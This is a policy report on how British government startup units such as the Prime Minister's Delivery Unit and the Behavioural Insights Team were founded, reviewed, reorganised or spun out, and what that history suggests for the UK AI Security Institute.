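# Startup units in British government and the prospects of the UK AI Security Institute

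## What a startup unit in British government is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff study the risks of advanced AI models and test the models, some of them before release (pre-deployment testing). Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute says on its website that its founders "designed AISI like a startup in the government", hoping to combine the authority of the state with the speed of a private company.

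British governments have built teams of this kind before. Tony Blair set up a Delivery Unit in 2001 to chase progress on public service targets, and later prime ministers and ministers set up teams to apply behavioural science to policy, to rebuild government websites and to buy Covid-19 vaccines. This report examines what became of those teams and whether their history helps predict what will happen to AISI.

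In this report, a startup unit is a small team inside central government that a prime minister or minister sets up quickly for one task. Outsiders lead it or make up part of its staff, and it has some freedom from normal civil service rules. The term has no legal meaning or precise boundary, but these features tend to appear together.

The most obvious feature of a startup unit is its single task, since an ordinary department has dozens of duties at once. The unit also has a sponsor, either the prime minister or another minister, whose personal backing gives it authority. A team of a hundred people cannot give orders to a department of many thousands, but officials tend to answer its requests faster when they think the prime minister wants to know. The leader often comes from outside the civil service (AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor), and the unit hires and pays in unusual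 ways because it wants skills that the civil service lacks or cannot afford. Finally, the unit produces something visible early, such as a working website or a signed contract, because it has no legal duties to justify its funding and needs results instead.

### The ordinary rules

Much of what makes such a unit unusual is freedom from rules that apply to everyone else, so the rules need some explaining.

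Hiring is the most heavily regulated part. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, selection for the civil service must be "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The *Recruitment Principles* (2018), published by the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, define these terms. Merit means that the job goes to the best available person, judged against published criteria. Fairness means that the process is unbiased and treats all candidates alike. Openness means that the department advertises the post publicly and lets anyone apply. A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and if there is only one post, the department must offer it to the top-ranked candidate.

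Ministers have a limited role in these appointments. They can agree the job description and the panel's membership and meet the shortlisted candidates, but they cannot sit on the panel or add or remove candidates. A prime minister who wants a particular entrepreneur to run a new unit therefore cannot, under the ordinary rules, simply give that person the job. Ministers can appoint special advisers, who are political appointees, without a competition. But the 2010 Act bars special advisers from managing any part of the civil service, so an entrepreneur appointed this way could champion the unit but not run it.

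Pay follows grade. The top grades form the Senior Civil Service, and the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment* page matches its Pay Band 2 to directors, Pay Band 3 to directors general and Pay Band 4 to permanent secretaries, the officials in charge of whole departments. One Pay Band 2 post offered up to £163k, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*. A department that wants to pay more than 20% above the salary it advertised must ask the Commission first, because better people might have applied had they known. Some units offer well above the usual salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, although its *Director AISI* advertisement offered at most £162,500.

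All public spending needs the Treasury's authority, according to HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026). The Treasury mostly gives this authority in advance, through a letter that sets limits for different types of spending. A department must ask for approval to spend above those limits. HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance* adds that if a transaction in certain controlled categories does not meet the agreed criteria, officials must treat it as "novel, contentious or repercussive" and get formal approval before committing any money. (Repercussive spending sets an expensive precedent for others.) A team set up to do something new will fairly often propose spending that counts as novel.

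Each permanent secretary is also the department's accounting officer, directly accountable to Parliament for its spending, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The accounting officer checks spending against four tests: regularity (proper legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister's plan fails one, the permanent secretary must ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead, and responsibility then passes to the minister. The UK government's *Ministerial Code* tells ministers to be mindful of this role.

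This arrangement is awkward for a startup unit. The head of the unit looks to the sponsor for guidance, but the permanent secretary of the host department answers to MPs for the unit's spending and may have had little say in founding it. The sponsor can win any single argument with the permanent secretary by issuing a direction, but directions are not a sensible way to settle routine disagreements.

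### How a recruitment exception works

A recruitment exception is permission to appoint a civil servant for a limited time without the usual open competition. The 2010 Act lets the Commission allow this where the needs of the civil service justify it, or to support certain government employment schemes. The Commission recognises ten categories, of which three suit a startup unit best:

- Exception 1, for temporary posts where urgency or a short term makes a full competition impractical.
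- Exception 3, for secondments, in which an outside employer lends a member of staff.
- Exception 4, for highly specialist skills that are not readily available in the civil service, where a competition would probably not find the right person in time.

Each appointment by exception normally lasts up to two years. The department writes a business case and, for most posts, makes the decision itself. The Commission later audits a sample of these decisions. The Commission must agree beforehand if the post is in Pay Band 2 or above, or pays that much; if the appointment would last more than two years; or, in most cases, if the same person has had another exception in the past 12 months. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, Kate Owen, now the Commission's chief executive, put the salary threshold at £97,000 and said the Commission can approve a case, approve it with conditions such as a shorter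 term, or reject it. She gave AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) counted 6,977 appointments by exception among 98,328 appointments in 2023/24, or about 7%. Most have nothing to do with startup units, and typical job titles include driving examiner and summer intern. In an example closer to a startup unit's hiring, a department that could not match industry salaries used an exception to bring in a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. For AISI, the Commission approved whole classes of posts at once, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

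Exception 4 changes only how people are recruited. Once hired, they are bound by the Civil Service Code, including its duties of impartiality and honesty, like other civil servants. Their appointments are also temporary. The Recruitment Principles let departments make some temporary staff in junior grades permanent without a new open competition, but not those hired under Exception 4. A specialist who wants to stay must win an open competition or get the Commission to approve an extension. If a unit hires its first team by exception, many of their terms will therefore end at about the same time, roughly two years after the unit is founded, when its sponsor may also have moved on.

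The Civil Service Commission has been paying closer attention to appointments made without competition. In its 2024 review, it found departments asking for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner, and told them to tighten their procedures. A year later, according to the Commission's *Exceptions* page, roughly half of the organisations had done so fully and the rest in part.

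### Why units are easy to create and easy to abolish

A British prime minister can create, merge, move or abolish parts of the government largely by announcing it. Officials call this a machinery-of-government change, and it usually needs no new Act of Parliament. The main legal constraint is the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, which covers transferring functions between ministers by Order in Council, a legal order that ministers make in the monarch's name. Either House of Parliament can annul an ordinary transfer order, but an order that dissolves a department needs both Houses to ask for it first. But the Act does not affect the prerogative, the old Crown powers that ministers now exercise without Parliament.

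In practice the constraint is loose. The Select Committee on Public Administration's *Third Special Report* contains the government's 2007 account of the rules. When Parliament gives a power to "the Secretary of State", any secretary of state can use it, and the prime minister can simply decide to reassign the responsibility. Only powers given by name to a particular minister need an order to move them. A typical startup unit has no legal powers of its own, so there may be no order at all when it moves.

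The committee objected to this. It wanted both Houses to approve significant changes before they happened, and it pointed out that governments lose expertise and institutional memory when they reorganise. The government of the day agreed about these losses but refused to require a vote, saying that it would impair the prime minister's ability to respond to events. The position is still roughly the same, and the legal paperwork can be completed well after the decision. The Government Digital Service changed departments in 2024, but the UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 All work packages* list dates the order on digital government functions to May 2025.

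This process can be quick. In July 2026, Andy Burnham reorganised the centre of government on his first full day as prime minister, according to the Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day*. Markson's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026) reports that Parliament learned of the reorganisation through a written statement. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, the changes included moving AISI to the Cabinet Office and dividing up the work of its old department.

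Nearly every new prime minister reorganises government departments, which is a problem for a startup unit. White and Dunleavy (2010), in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, found only one since 1950 who had left the departments as they were. Eight new prime ministers have taken office since 2001, six of them in the ten years from July 2016, so a unit that lasts even five years will probably see at least one new prime minister.

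Large departments have some protection because of their size. The Institute for Government estimates that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million, and that one large merger cost about £175 million. A prime minister might hesitate to spend that much, though many have not. A team of a hundred people in another organisation's building is much cheaper to move or close.

A clear purpose also seems to protect government bodies. In Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*, Patrick Diamond, a former head of policy planning in No 10, and Vijay Luthra, a former civil servant, argue that the tax authority and the work and pensions department lasted because they had a solid institutional reason to exist. They say Gordon Brown created the universities and skills department in 2007 to solve a cabinet management problem, and it was gone within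 two years. They recommend setting the purpose of No 10 North, Burnham's new office for devolution and local growth, in statute so that the office can outlast him. Their evidence comes from departments, and it is unclear how far it applies to small teams. A unit with an excellent reason to exist can still lose its place because a bigger body could do the same work.

### Stages and ends

It helps to compare units at the same four stages: founding, early results, departure, and review or reorganisation. At founding, the questions are who founded the unit, for what task, and with which freedoms. For early results, they are what the unit produced in its first year or two and who noticed. For departure, the question is what happened when the sponsor left office or the founding head left the unit. For review or reorganisation, it is how the next one affected the unit.

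The possible ends differ mostly in how much of the unit survives and how hard the change is to reverse.

| End | What happens | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The team stops work and its staff disperse | A new founding, probably with new people |
| Absorption | A larger body takes over the people and the work, and the unit loses its separate existence or its special freedoms | A minister who wants to separate it again |
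| Relocation | The unit changes departments but keeps its identity and freedoms | Another announcement |
| Spin-out | A company, charity or mutual takes over the team and sells or provides its services | A purchase, or a new team inside government |
| Statutory footing | An Act of Parliament gives the unit its existence, duties or powers | Another Act |

Founders can plan for closure from the start by including a sunset clause, a commitment to close the unit on a set date unless it has met stated goals. Spin-out is the least familiar of the five endings. The standard British example is the Behavioural Insights Team, which began in the Cabinet Office. The Civil Service's *The Cabinet Office at 100* (2016) described it as "spun out of government". Statutory footing counts as an ending because the unit, though it carries on, no longer depends on one politician's goodwill.

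Relocation and absorption can look identical when they are announced. The difference is in what the unit can still do a year or so later. If it keeps its name but can no longer do its own hiring or choose its own work, it has been absorbed.

A unit may skip a stage, go through two in the same week, or relocate twice before another body absorbs it. The checklist may also overstate how much the sponsor's departure matters. It would do so if units regularly kept their powers after the sponsor left, or lost them while the sponsor was still in office and supportive.

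### The six cases

Six units fit the definition and have enough of a public record to follow: the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit (2001), the Behavioural Insights Team (2010), the Government Digital Service (2011), the Vaccine Taskforce (2020), the Incubator for AI (2023) and AISI. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments founded them. Four began at the centre of government, which the Institute for Government (2024) defines as No 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, while the Vaccine Taskforce and AISI began in ordinary departments. Their tasks range from an emergency purchase to open-ended research, and what became of them also varies. This variety makes the other five units more useful to compare with AISI.

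Many other units could have been on the list. Keir Starmer's Mission Delivery Unit did a job that overlapped with that of Blair's Delivery Unit, and it lasted about a year before No 10 absorbed it, as Civil Service World's *Ministerial reshuffles and the centre of government* describes. No 10 North and the AI Taskforce that Burnham announced alongside it are only months old. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, is like a startup unit in many ways, but Parliament created it by an Act, so it never depended on a sponsor in the same way. There are surely also small teams that ministers announced with enthusiasm and that disappeared before anyone wrote much about them. Their absence probably makes the six units on the list look more successful than startup units are in general.

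## The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit: closed by a new government, then revived

Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in June 2001, just after he won a second term, to make sure departments kept his promises on public services. He thought too little had improved in his first term, although departments already had plenty of targets. *Civil Service Reform in the Real World* (Panchamia and Thomas, 2014) traces these targets, called Public Service Agreements, to 1998, when Ed Balls, the chancellor's economic adviser, ordered them two days before the Treasury was due to announce a different scheme. Departments hurriedly wrote about 600. The Treasury had already settled the departments' budgets, so it had no way to enforce the targets. A revision in 2000 cut the number to 160.

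Leading politicians thought the only real progress on their priorities had come from the education department's school standards team, which Michael Barber ran. Before the 2001 election, Barber and Jeremy Heywood, Blair's principal private secretary, worked out how to apply the same approach to other services. Barber then became the first head of the new Delivery Unit, which was part of the Cabinet Office.

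Barber had £2 million to spend on consultants and a staff of about 40, many of whom he picked himself from the civil service, local government and consultancies. The unit covered only 17 of the agreements, in the Home Office and the departments for health, education and transport. He chose areas where his staff had some expertise and where progress was easy to measure. The departments were still responsible for hitting the targets.

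Treasury officials were suspicious at first because they thought the unit would undercut their own work on targets. Heywood spent a lot of time reassuring the Treasury's permanent secretary, and Barber's team eventually moved into the Treasury building. Barber also had the advantage of already knowing several of the ministers whose departments he was about to chase, including David Blunkett, his old boss at education, who had just become home secretary.

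### How the method worked

The target for hospital emergency departments in England is a good example of the method. Ministers had promised that patients would wait no more than four hours before staff admitted them, transferred them or sent them home. They later set the target at 98% of patients by the end of 2004, because some patients need to stay longer for medical reasons. In 2002, 77% of patients left emergency departments within four hours, according to the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

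The next step was to draw a trajectory, a line from the current figure to the target with an expected value for each date in between. The emergency target had an interim goal of 90% by the end of March 2003. Real trajectories did not have to be straight, but a straight line from that goal to 98% at the end of 2004 rises by about 0.4 percentage points a month and passes through roughly 95% in May 2004. The National Audit Office's figure for April to June 2004 was 94.7%, almost exactly on the line. With monthly data and a trajectory, officials can see a year before the deadline that a target is slipping, while they still have time to act.

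Barber's team then rated each target red, amber-red, amber-green or green. The colour showed how likely the department was to hit the target, so a department could get a poor rating even if its current figures looked respectable. Departments could contest a rating only if they had evidence, and Panchamia and Thomas report that they rarely did. The team produced its first league table four months after the unit opened, and the ratings later became a regular part of its six-monthly reports.

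The most important part of the method was the stocktake, a meeting that Blair chaired with each of the four departments every couple of months. It lasted one to three hours. The secretary of state and the permanent secretary attended, along with the cabinet secretary, a Treasury minister and the official in charge of the target. Barber opened with a short presentation on one problem, and Blair then questioned the minister. At one meeting he told the health secretary, Alan Milburn, "This target looks like it has plateaued, Alan."

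If a target was off track, staff from the unit and the department carried out a priority review together, usually six weeks of intensive work to find out what was blocking progress. The review ended with a list of actions in order of importance. Barber made a point of never taking credit for the results. Officials who had resented the unit as one more demand from the centre came to value its help, and some departments adopted the same tools.

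A department's funding did not depend on whether it hit its targets. Ministers and officials made an effort because they would soon have to explain the figures to the prime minister, who sometimes spent half a day a week on the stocktakes.

### Whether services improved, and the problem of gaming

Panchamia and Thomas conclude that the unit's priority areas produced a strong set of successes, some of which lasted long after the unit had gone. They rely heavily on interviews with ministers and officials who had worked with the system, and Peter Thomas had been the unit's interim head, so their verdict is friendly. They offer a useful comparison with the agreements outside the 17 priorities, which the Treasury was supposed to monitor without stocktakes. Officials regarded that monitoring as window dressing. The comparison is imperfect because Barber had picked targets that suited his method.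 Spending on the health service was also rising quickly in these years, which would have shortened waits somewhat anyway.

The main objection to the method is that it encouraged gaming, which means improving the measured number without improving the service. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made this case in *What's measured is what matters*, a 2006 article on targets in English health care. The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the emergency department, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them in time. Ambulance crews had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over.

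Bevan and Hood complained that nobody had systematically audited the figures, so nobody could say how much of the improvement was real. Some of it very probably was, because to fake the whole fall in long emergency waits between 2002 and 2004, hospitals would have had to hide nearly one patient in five. But the pressure to game a target is likely to be greatest where the method works best, because a minister who must explain a lack of progress to the prime minister badly wants better figures.

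The people who ran the system accepted part of the criticism. A committee of MPs had warned about gaming in 2003, and the next year the chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked Barber and Nicholas Macpherson, a senior Treasury official, to review the future of targets. The resulting report recommended less prescriptive targets and more freedom for local staff, but did not recommend abandoning targets. Defenders of the system say the targets improved as officials learned from the side effects, and that clear targets let officials know what to work on even when their ministers changed.

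### Losing Barber and Blair

The unit began to lose influence while Blair was still in office. By 2003–04 he was preoccupied with the Iraq war and with pressure from Brown to stand down, and he had less time for stocktakes. Once departments no longer expected to face him regularly, Barber's team sometimes struggled to get them to act.

Barber resigned in June 2005, and several of the unit's most talented people left too. One official told a researcher that the unit "ceased to become as effective the moment that Michael left". His successor, Ian Watmore, a former UK head of the consultancy Accenture, did not start until January 2006. Watmore broadened the unit's work to include Capability Reviews, which assessed whether whole departments were well enough led to do their jobs. Barber had noticed that departments were too weak to sustain reform by themselves, so the reviews were sensible, but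 they took the unit further from its short list of targets.

Blair's resignation in 2007 could easily have ended the unit, since most people in government saw it as his personal tool. It survived because Treasury officials had already planned a role for it, and because many of Brown's advisers moved with him to No 10 when he became prime minister. The unit formally became part of the Treasury. Watmore left the same month, and the unit had no head for about three months until Ray Shostak, a Treasury official, took over.

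His job was much bigger than Barber's. The unit now supported 30 priorities, most of which involved several departments, and only about a third of the 153 measures under them had targets. Cabinet committees took over questioning ministers, who rarely had to face Brown in person. Departments also had little reason to help with a goal that belonged mainly to another department. A former permanent secretary said it was hard to motivate them to be "a good number-two or number-three player". But during the 2008 financial crisis, Brown revived something like the stocktakes, chairing monthly meetings on economic programmes and challenging ministers face to face.

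The coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats abolished the unit and the agreements as soon as it took office in May 2010. The Conservatives had campaigned against what they called "target culture". They also argued that a government cannot control outcomes such as how happy older people are, and so should not promise them. Some senior officials believed that the unit could have worked for any government, but they had not managed to present it as anything other than a Labour project. Each department instead published a list of actions with due dates, which committed it to completing the actions on time but not to achieving particular outcomes.

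### Copies abroad

By the time the unit closed, the World Bank was recommending its approach to other governments, and the Obama administration had introduced performance goals modelled on Public Service Agreements. In the Institute for Government's *Tracking delivery* (2017), Jen Gold counted 31 similar delivery units supporting governments in some 25 countries. Over half of them were less than two years old, according to Public Finance Focus' *Delivery units not inherently effective, says UK think-tank IfG*. A later and broader survey, *Global mapping of delivery approaches*, found 152 cases in 80 countries, including provincial and local ones, but no model common to them all.

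The results have been mixed. The Global Government Forum's *Rush of new delivery units enjoying mixed success, says think tank* reports that street crime in Malaysia fell by 33% in the year after a delivery unit took it on. This figure is open to the same doubts as the English hospital figures. Other units stagnated or closed, usually with less publicity than when they opened.

Gold drew up ten warning signs that a delivery unit is in trouble. Civil Service World's *New research* lists several of them, the first being that the head of the unit has lost access to the political sponsor. Others are a vague mandate, too many priorities and an office far from the sponsor's. Blair's unit had shown at least two of these signs. It got less of the prime minister's time from about 2003 and had far more priorities from 2007. Its move to the Treasury is harder to judge, because the move took it further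 from No 10 but officials at the time thought the Treasury's power over departments made it a natural place for the unit.

### The revivals

Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for abolishing the unit, later called this "a terrible mistake", according to the Institute for Government's *How to make delivery units work*. The coalition brought the function back in 2012 as the Implementation Unit in the Cabinet Office. It used many of the same people and tools, and held regular stocktakes on subjects that interested the prime minister. But one official told Panchamia and Thomas that "I've never felt less scrutinised by the centre", adding that this was pleasant but felt completely wrong.

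Boris Johnson revived the original name in 2021, after asking Barber for a rapid review of how the government monitored delivery. He reportedly wanted the new unit to work on recovery from the pandemic and on "levelling up", his programme for poorer regions. The Institute for Government warned that both covered a huge range of policies and that the unit might repeat the mistakes of the later Labour years.

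Keir Starmer brought Barber back again in 2024, as an adviser, and set up the Mission Delivery Unit in the Cabinet Office to pursue five long-term "missions". These were soon replaced by six milestones and then by three priorities, as Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones* recounts. In September 2025 Starmer moved the work into No 10 under a new minister, Darren Jones. The following January he appointed Axel Heitmueller, his health adviser, to run the unit, which was again called the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. In May 2026 Jones announced that every department would have its own delivery team led by a senior official. He had little time to carry this out before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July.

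It is unclear whether the unit still exists under Burnham. According to Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*, Haigh is responsible for coordinating and delivering priorities across government, and Burnham left Jones's old post empty. The UK government's fact sheet on the July reorganisation does not mention a delivery unit, and neither does *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency* (Markson, 2026), which covers the senior appointments that followed. The OneGov Delivery Agency runs services such as pensions, security vetting and official cars, so it is not a successor despite its name. In August, Barber (2026) urged Burnham in *Ending rough sleeping is a bold goal* to apply "the science of delivery" to his pledge on street homelessness.

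## The Behavioural Insights Team: from a Cabinet Office team to a company owned by a charity

In July 2010, two months after abolishing the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, the coalition government created a startup unit of its own, the Behavioural Insights Team, to apply behavioural science, the study of how people actually make decisions, to public policy. Journalists called it the "nudge unit" after *Nudge*, a 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that had impressed David Cameron. A nudge changes how people see a choice without banning any option or significantly changing what the options cost. For example, many people never get round to joining a pension, so an employer can sign new staff up automatically and let them opt out.

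David Halpern, a psychologist, joined as director in October 2010 on secondment from the Institute for Government. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2010–11* (2011), he had a staff of eight in the Cabinet Office, a group of academic advisers and links to Thaler. Gus O'Donnell, then cabinet secretary (the most senior civil servant), chaired a quarterly steering board that agreed the team's priorities. Oliver Letwin, who had abolished the Delivery Unit, met the team regularly. The offices of Cameron and of Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat deputy prime minister, both sent it work. Halpern therefore had backers in both coalition parties and in the civil service, whereas Barber had relied mainly on Blair.

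The team cost about £520,000 a year to run, according to a 2013 report by MrWeb, a market research news site.

### The two-year limit

The team's founders gave it a sunset clause. The government would close it in July 2012 unless it had:

- transformed two major areas of policy
- spread understanding of behavioural science across government
- achieved a return of at least ten times its cost.

The team later wrote on the website of Nesta, an innovation charity, that this was its own theory applied to itself. Closure was the default, so somebody had to decide to keep the team open, whereas most government units carry on until a minister decides to close them.

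The review went well. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) reports that the team had met all three goals, saved around 22 times its cost, and identified measures that would save at least £300 million over the next five years. Cameron and the cabinet secretary gave it two more years of Cabinet Office work and let it charge outside clients for projects with a social purpose. Neither man was impartial, since Cameron had created the team and the previous cabinet secretary had chaired its board.

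Other accounts give different returns. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit organisation, puts the return at thirty times the cost, and the team's account on the Nesta website puts it at more than a hundred times. The estimates probably differ because they mix money already saved with forecasts. At £520,000 a year, two years of the team cost about £1 million, so a 22-fold return would be roughly £23 million. The £300 million forecast would be nearly 300 times the cost. All these figures exceed the tenfold target, but they depend on the team's own estimates of what would have happened without it. In a written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (2016), the minister Ben Gummer said that the team did not track the cumulative impact of its work.

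The goal of transforming two policy areas was vaguer, and the team later admitted that it had not completely transformed any. But the tenfold target seems to have influenced what the team worked on. Its first priorities were public health, consumer policy and energy efficiency, where savings are slow to appear and hard to attribute. In early 2011, at the steering board's request, it began moving staff to work on crime and on fraud, debt and error. Unpaid taxes and fines suited a team with a deadline, because a change in payments shows up within weeks.

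### A cheap way to test policy

The team's main product was the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers divide people into groups at random, treat the groups differently and compare the results. Large groups chosen at random should be similar in every other way, so a difference in the results is probably due to the treatment.

Randomised trials are often expensive in medicine, but they can cost very little in government. A tax office already sends thousands of reminder letters and records who pays. To run a trial, it only needs to print several versions of the letter, assign them at random and compare how many people pay.

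The team ran trials on many subjects. In one with the courts service, personalised text messages were six times as effective as final warning letters at getting people to pay fines. In another, householders were far more likely to insulate their lofts if someone offered to clear the loft first, although the effect was smaller when they had to pay the commercial price. The team also worked with a jobcentre in Loughton, Essex, to start talking to claimants about work sooner and to help them plan specific steps. The early results were promising. According to Nesta, a later trial with more than 110,000 people produced a 3% increase in the number who stopped needing income support.

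### The tax letters

The best-documented British trials are two experiments on late taxpayers, which the team ran with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports both. Michael Hallsworth worked for the team.

The first involved 101,471 people who had missed a payment deadline on 31 July 2011 and owed between £400 and £100,000. HMRC divided them into six groups of about 17,000. One group received the standard reminder, and each of the others received the same reminder with one or two extra sentences. About 36% of people paid something within 23 days, the last point before a second reminder could arrive, and about 80% did so within 70 days. The table shows how much each addition changed these rates, in percentage points.

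| Message added to the standard letter | Change after 23 days | Change after 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nine out of ten people pay on time | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| The UK message, plus a statement that the recipient is in a very small minority | +3.8 or +5.1 | +1.0 |
| Paying tax means everyone gains from public services | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Not paying tax means everyone loses out on public services | +1.6 | +0.5 |

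The minority message has two figures because the estimate rose from 3.8 to 5.1 points when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and size of debt. This is a little odd, since the same adjustment barely changed the estimates for the other letters. By day 70, only the minority message had a statistically significant effect.

HMRC sent the letters over several days, so the researchers could measure the effect of getting any reminder by comparing people whose letters had arrived with people whose letters were still in the post. A reminder raised the payment rate by about 7 percentage points, more than any of the extra sentences did.

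The researchers estimated the money involved by multiplying the 16,515 people who got the minority message by their average debt of £2,811 and by 3.8%. This gives about £1.8 million that HMRC would not otherwise have had by day 23. The figure for all five messages together was £4.9 million.

The second experiment, a year later, involved 119,527 people and 14 versions of the letter. The minority message worked again, raising payment by 4.2 points. The most effective letter, which raised payment by 5.0 points, combined a statement about the recipient's local area with one about people who had similar debts. Some less psychological additions also did well. A plain warning that HMRC was charging interest raised payment by 3.9 points, and information about how to pay raised it by 3.2.

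These are solid results, but smaller than the team's early publicity suggested. The team's first annual update reported that a letter about local payment habits raised payment by around 15 points. In the 2012 experiment, the local-area message alone raised it by only 2.2 points. The earlier trial may have covered different taxpayers or a different period.

The experiments also measured when people paid, and most of the extra early payers would have paid within ten weeks anyway. Hallsworth and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the money was new revenue. At the 3% annual interest HMRC charged late payers, having £4.9 million seven weeks early is worth only about £19,000. HMRC also made fewer phone calls and visits to debtors, which may have saved more, but it could not give the researchers reliable costs. The changes were still worthwhile because adding a sentence costs almost nothing.

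It is also unclear how well the results apply elsewhere. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) count as many as 71 tax-nudge interventions around the world and note that such experiments sometimes produce opposing results. In a similar Austrian experiment on unpaid television licences, messages about morality and other people's behaviour had no significant effect.

### How much nudges usually achieve

Individual successes are a poor guide to what a nudge unit achieves on average, because a team naturally talks most about its best trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, avoided this problem by collecting every trial, successful or not, run by the US federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences and the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. After leaving out trials they could not compare, they had 126, covering 23 million people.

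On average, a nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17% to between 18% and 19%. In a comparison group of trials from academic journals, nudges raised it by an average of 8.7 points.

The main reason for the difference is selective publication. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the academic sample as 26 trials, in which half the nudges went to groups of fewer than about 500 people. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. If the true effect is 1 or 2 points, most such trials will find nothing statistically significant, and a few will find a large effect by luck. Researchers tend to write up those few, and journals tend to publish them, so the published average is much too high. The typical group in the government trials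 had about 10,000 people, and the units kept records of every result.

The 2022 version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person or redesigned the choices on offer, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. Involving academics in a government trial did not make its effect larger.

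The British tax letters are fairly consistent with this. The 5-point letters were the best of many, and the average effect across all the new messages was 2.2 points in the first experiment and 2.9 in the second. The 1.4-point figure may also understate what nudge units can do, since a department can test several versions and adopt only the best. The units could also rarely change defaults, such as automatic pension enrolment, which tend to have larger effects.

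Critics see the small average as a reason to give up on general-purpose nudges. The Behavioral Scientist's *Bad news for nudges* calls for solutions that suit particular people and contexts instead of "magical, one-size-fits-all thinking". Nesta replies that 60% of the interventions in the American trials cost nothing extra to deliver, and that many expensive policies have no demonstrated effect at all. Both points are reasonable, because adding a sentence to a letter is worth its small cost but will not do much about obesity or unemployment.

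### Leaving government

The team began to leave government in 2012, when it was allowed to charge outside clients. Its first two paying partners were the government of New South Wales in Australia and a housing association in Norfolk. In 2013 the Cabinet Office began looking for a commercial partner for the team, which became the first policy unit to leave central government in this way. The Cabinet Office's *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner for the Behavioural Insights* describes the process as driven by the staff.

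Nesta won the competition, and the spin-out took place on 5 February 2014.

Nesta, the employees and the government jointly owned the new company. BBC News' *'Nudge unit' sold off to charity and employees* reported that each would own a third, although Nesta's actual share was 30%. The 16 staff moved into Nesta's offices, with Halpern as chief executive.

Halpern told the BBC that "staff retention" was a major motivation for the spin-out. A company could ignore civil service pay grades and offer bonuses. Another reason was that foreign governments, charities and local authorities wanted more help than a small Cabinet Office team could give. The spin-out also suited Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, who wanted mutuals, organisations partly owned by their employees, to provide more public services. He said the government had kept a stake so that it would benefit if the company did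 very well.

The terms gave the company a secure start. According to the Cabinet Office's *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014), the company would keep providing the Cabinet Office with the same level of service. A framework agreement let any British public body hire it directly, and the Cabinet Office had representatives on its board.

Ministers at first refused to disclose the price Nesta had paid, but changed their minds after the National Audit Office raised concerns, according to The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering ‘Nudge Unit’ for £2m*. The price was £1.9 million, but Nesta was providing it to the new company as a mixture of financing and services, so it was unclear how much money would change hands.

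Civil service unions called the deal "backdoor privatisation". Taxpayers had paid to develop the team's methods and reputation, and the government would now pay a company for work its own staff had been doing. The magazine Private Eye later criticised the fees the company charged departments, according to Daily Research News' *Nesta Buys 'Nudge Unit' Behavioural Insights* (2021).

Civil Service World's *Mutuals are best when nudged* raised a more practical worry about turning other government units into companies. The Government Digital Service could in theory compete in the private sector too, but many of its staff had joined to do public service. If it became a company, larger technology firms might hire them away.

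### The sale to Nesta

The company grew quickly. By 2021 it had around 250 staff, annual turnover of more than £20 million and offices in several countries, and it had run more than 700 randomised trials. That December, Nesta bought the 70% it did not already own for £15.4 million, which valued the whole company at £22 million. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, £6.6 million went to the Cabinet Office for its 30% stake, £6.05 million to a trust for employees and £2.75 million to individual shareholders.

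These figures are relevant to the unions' objection. If £1.9 million was a fair price for 30% in 2014, the company was then worth about £6 million, and its value had more than tripled by 2021. The government shared in that growth because it had kept a stake. It gave up a larger share of the gains to Nesta and the staff, but much of the growth came from foreign and private clients whom a Cabinet Office team could not have served on the same scale. A full assessment would also need to include the fees departments paid in the meantime.

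Nesta wanted the company's skill in running trials for its own goals, which include halving obesity and cutting household carbon emissions. The company still does paid consultancy and reinvests its profits in social projects. Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2025) describes the company as the charity's "global consultancy". Nesta, including the Behavioural Insights Team, had turnover of £55.3 million and 512 employees in the year to March 2025, according to the company data site Endole. Halpern is now the company's president emeritus, and Ravi Gurumurthy is group chief executive of Nesta.

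### Why the team could leave, and what government kept

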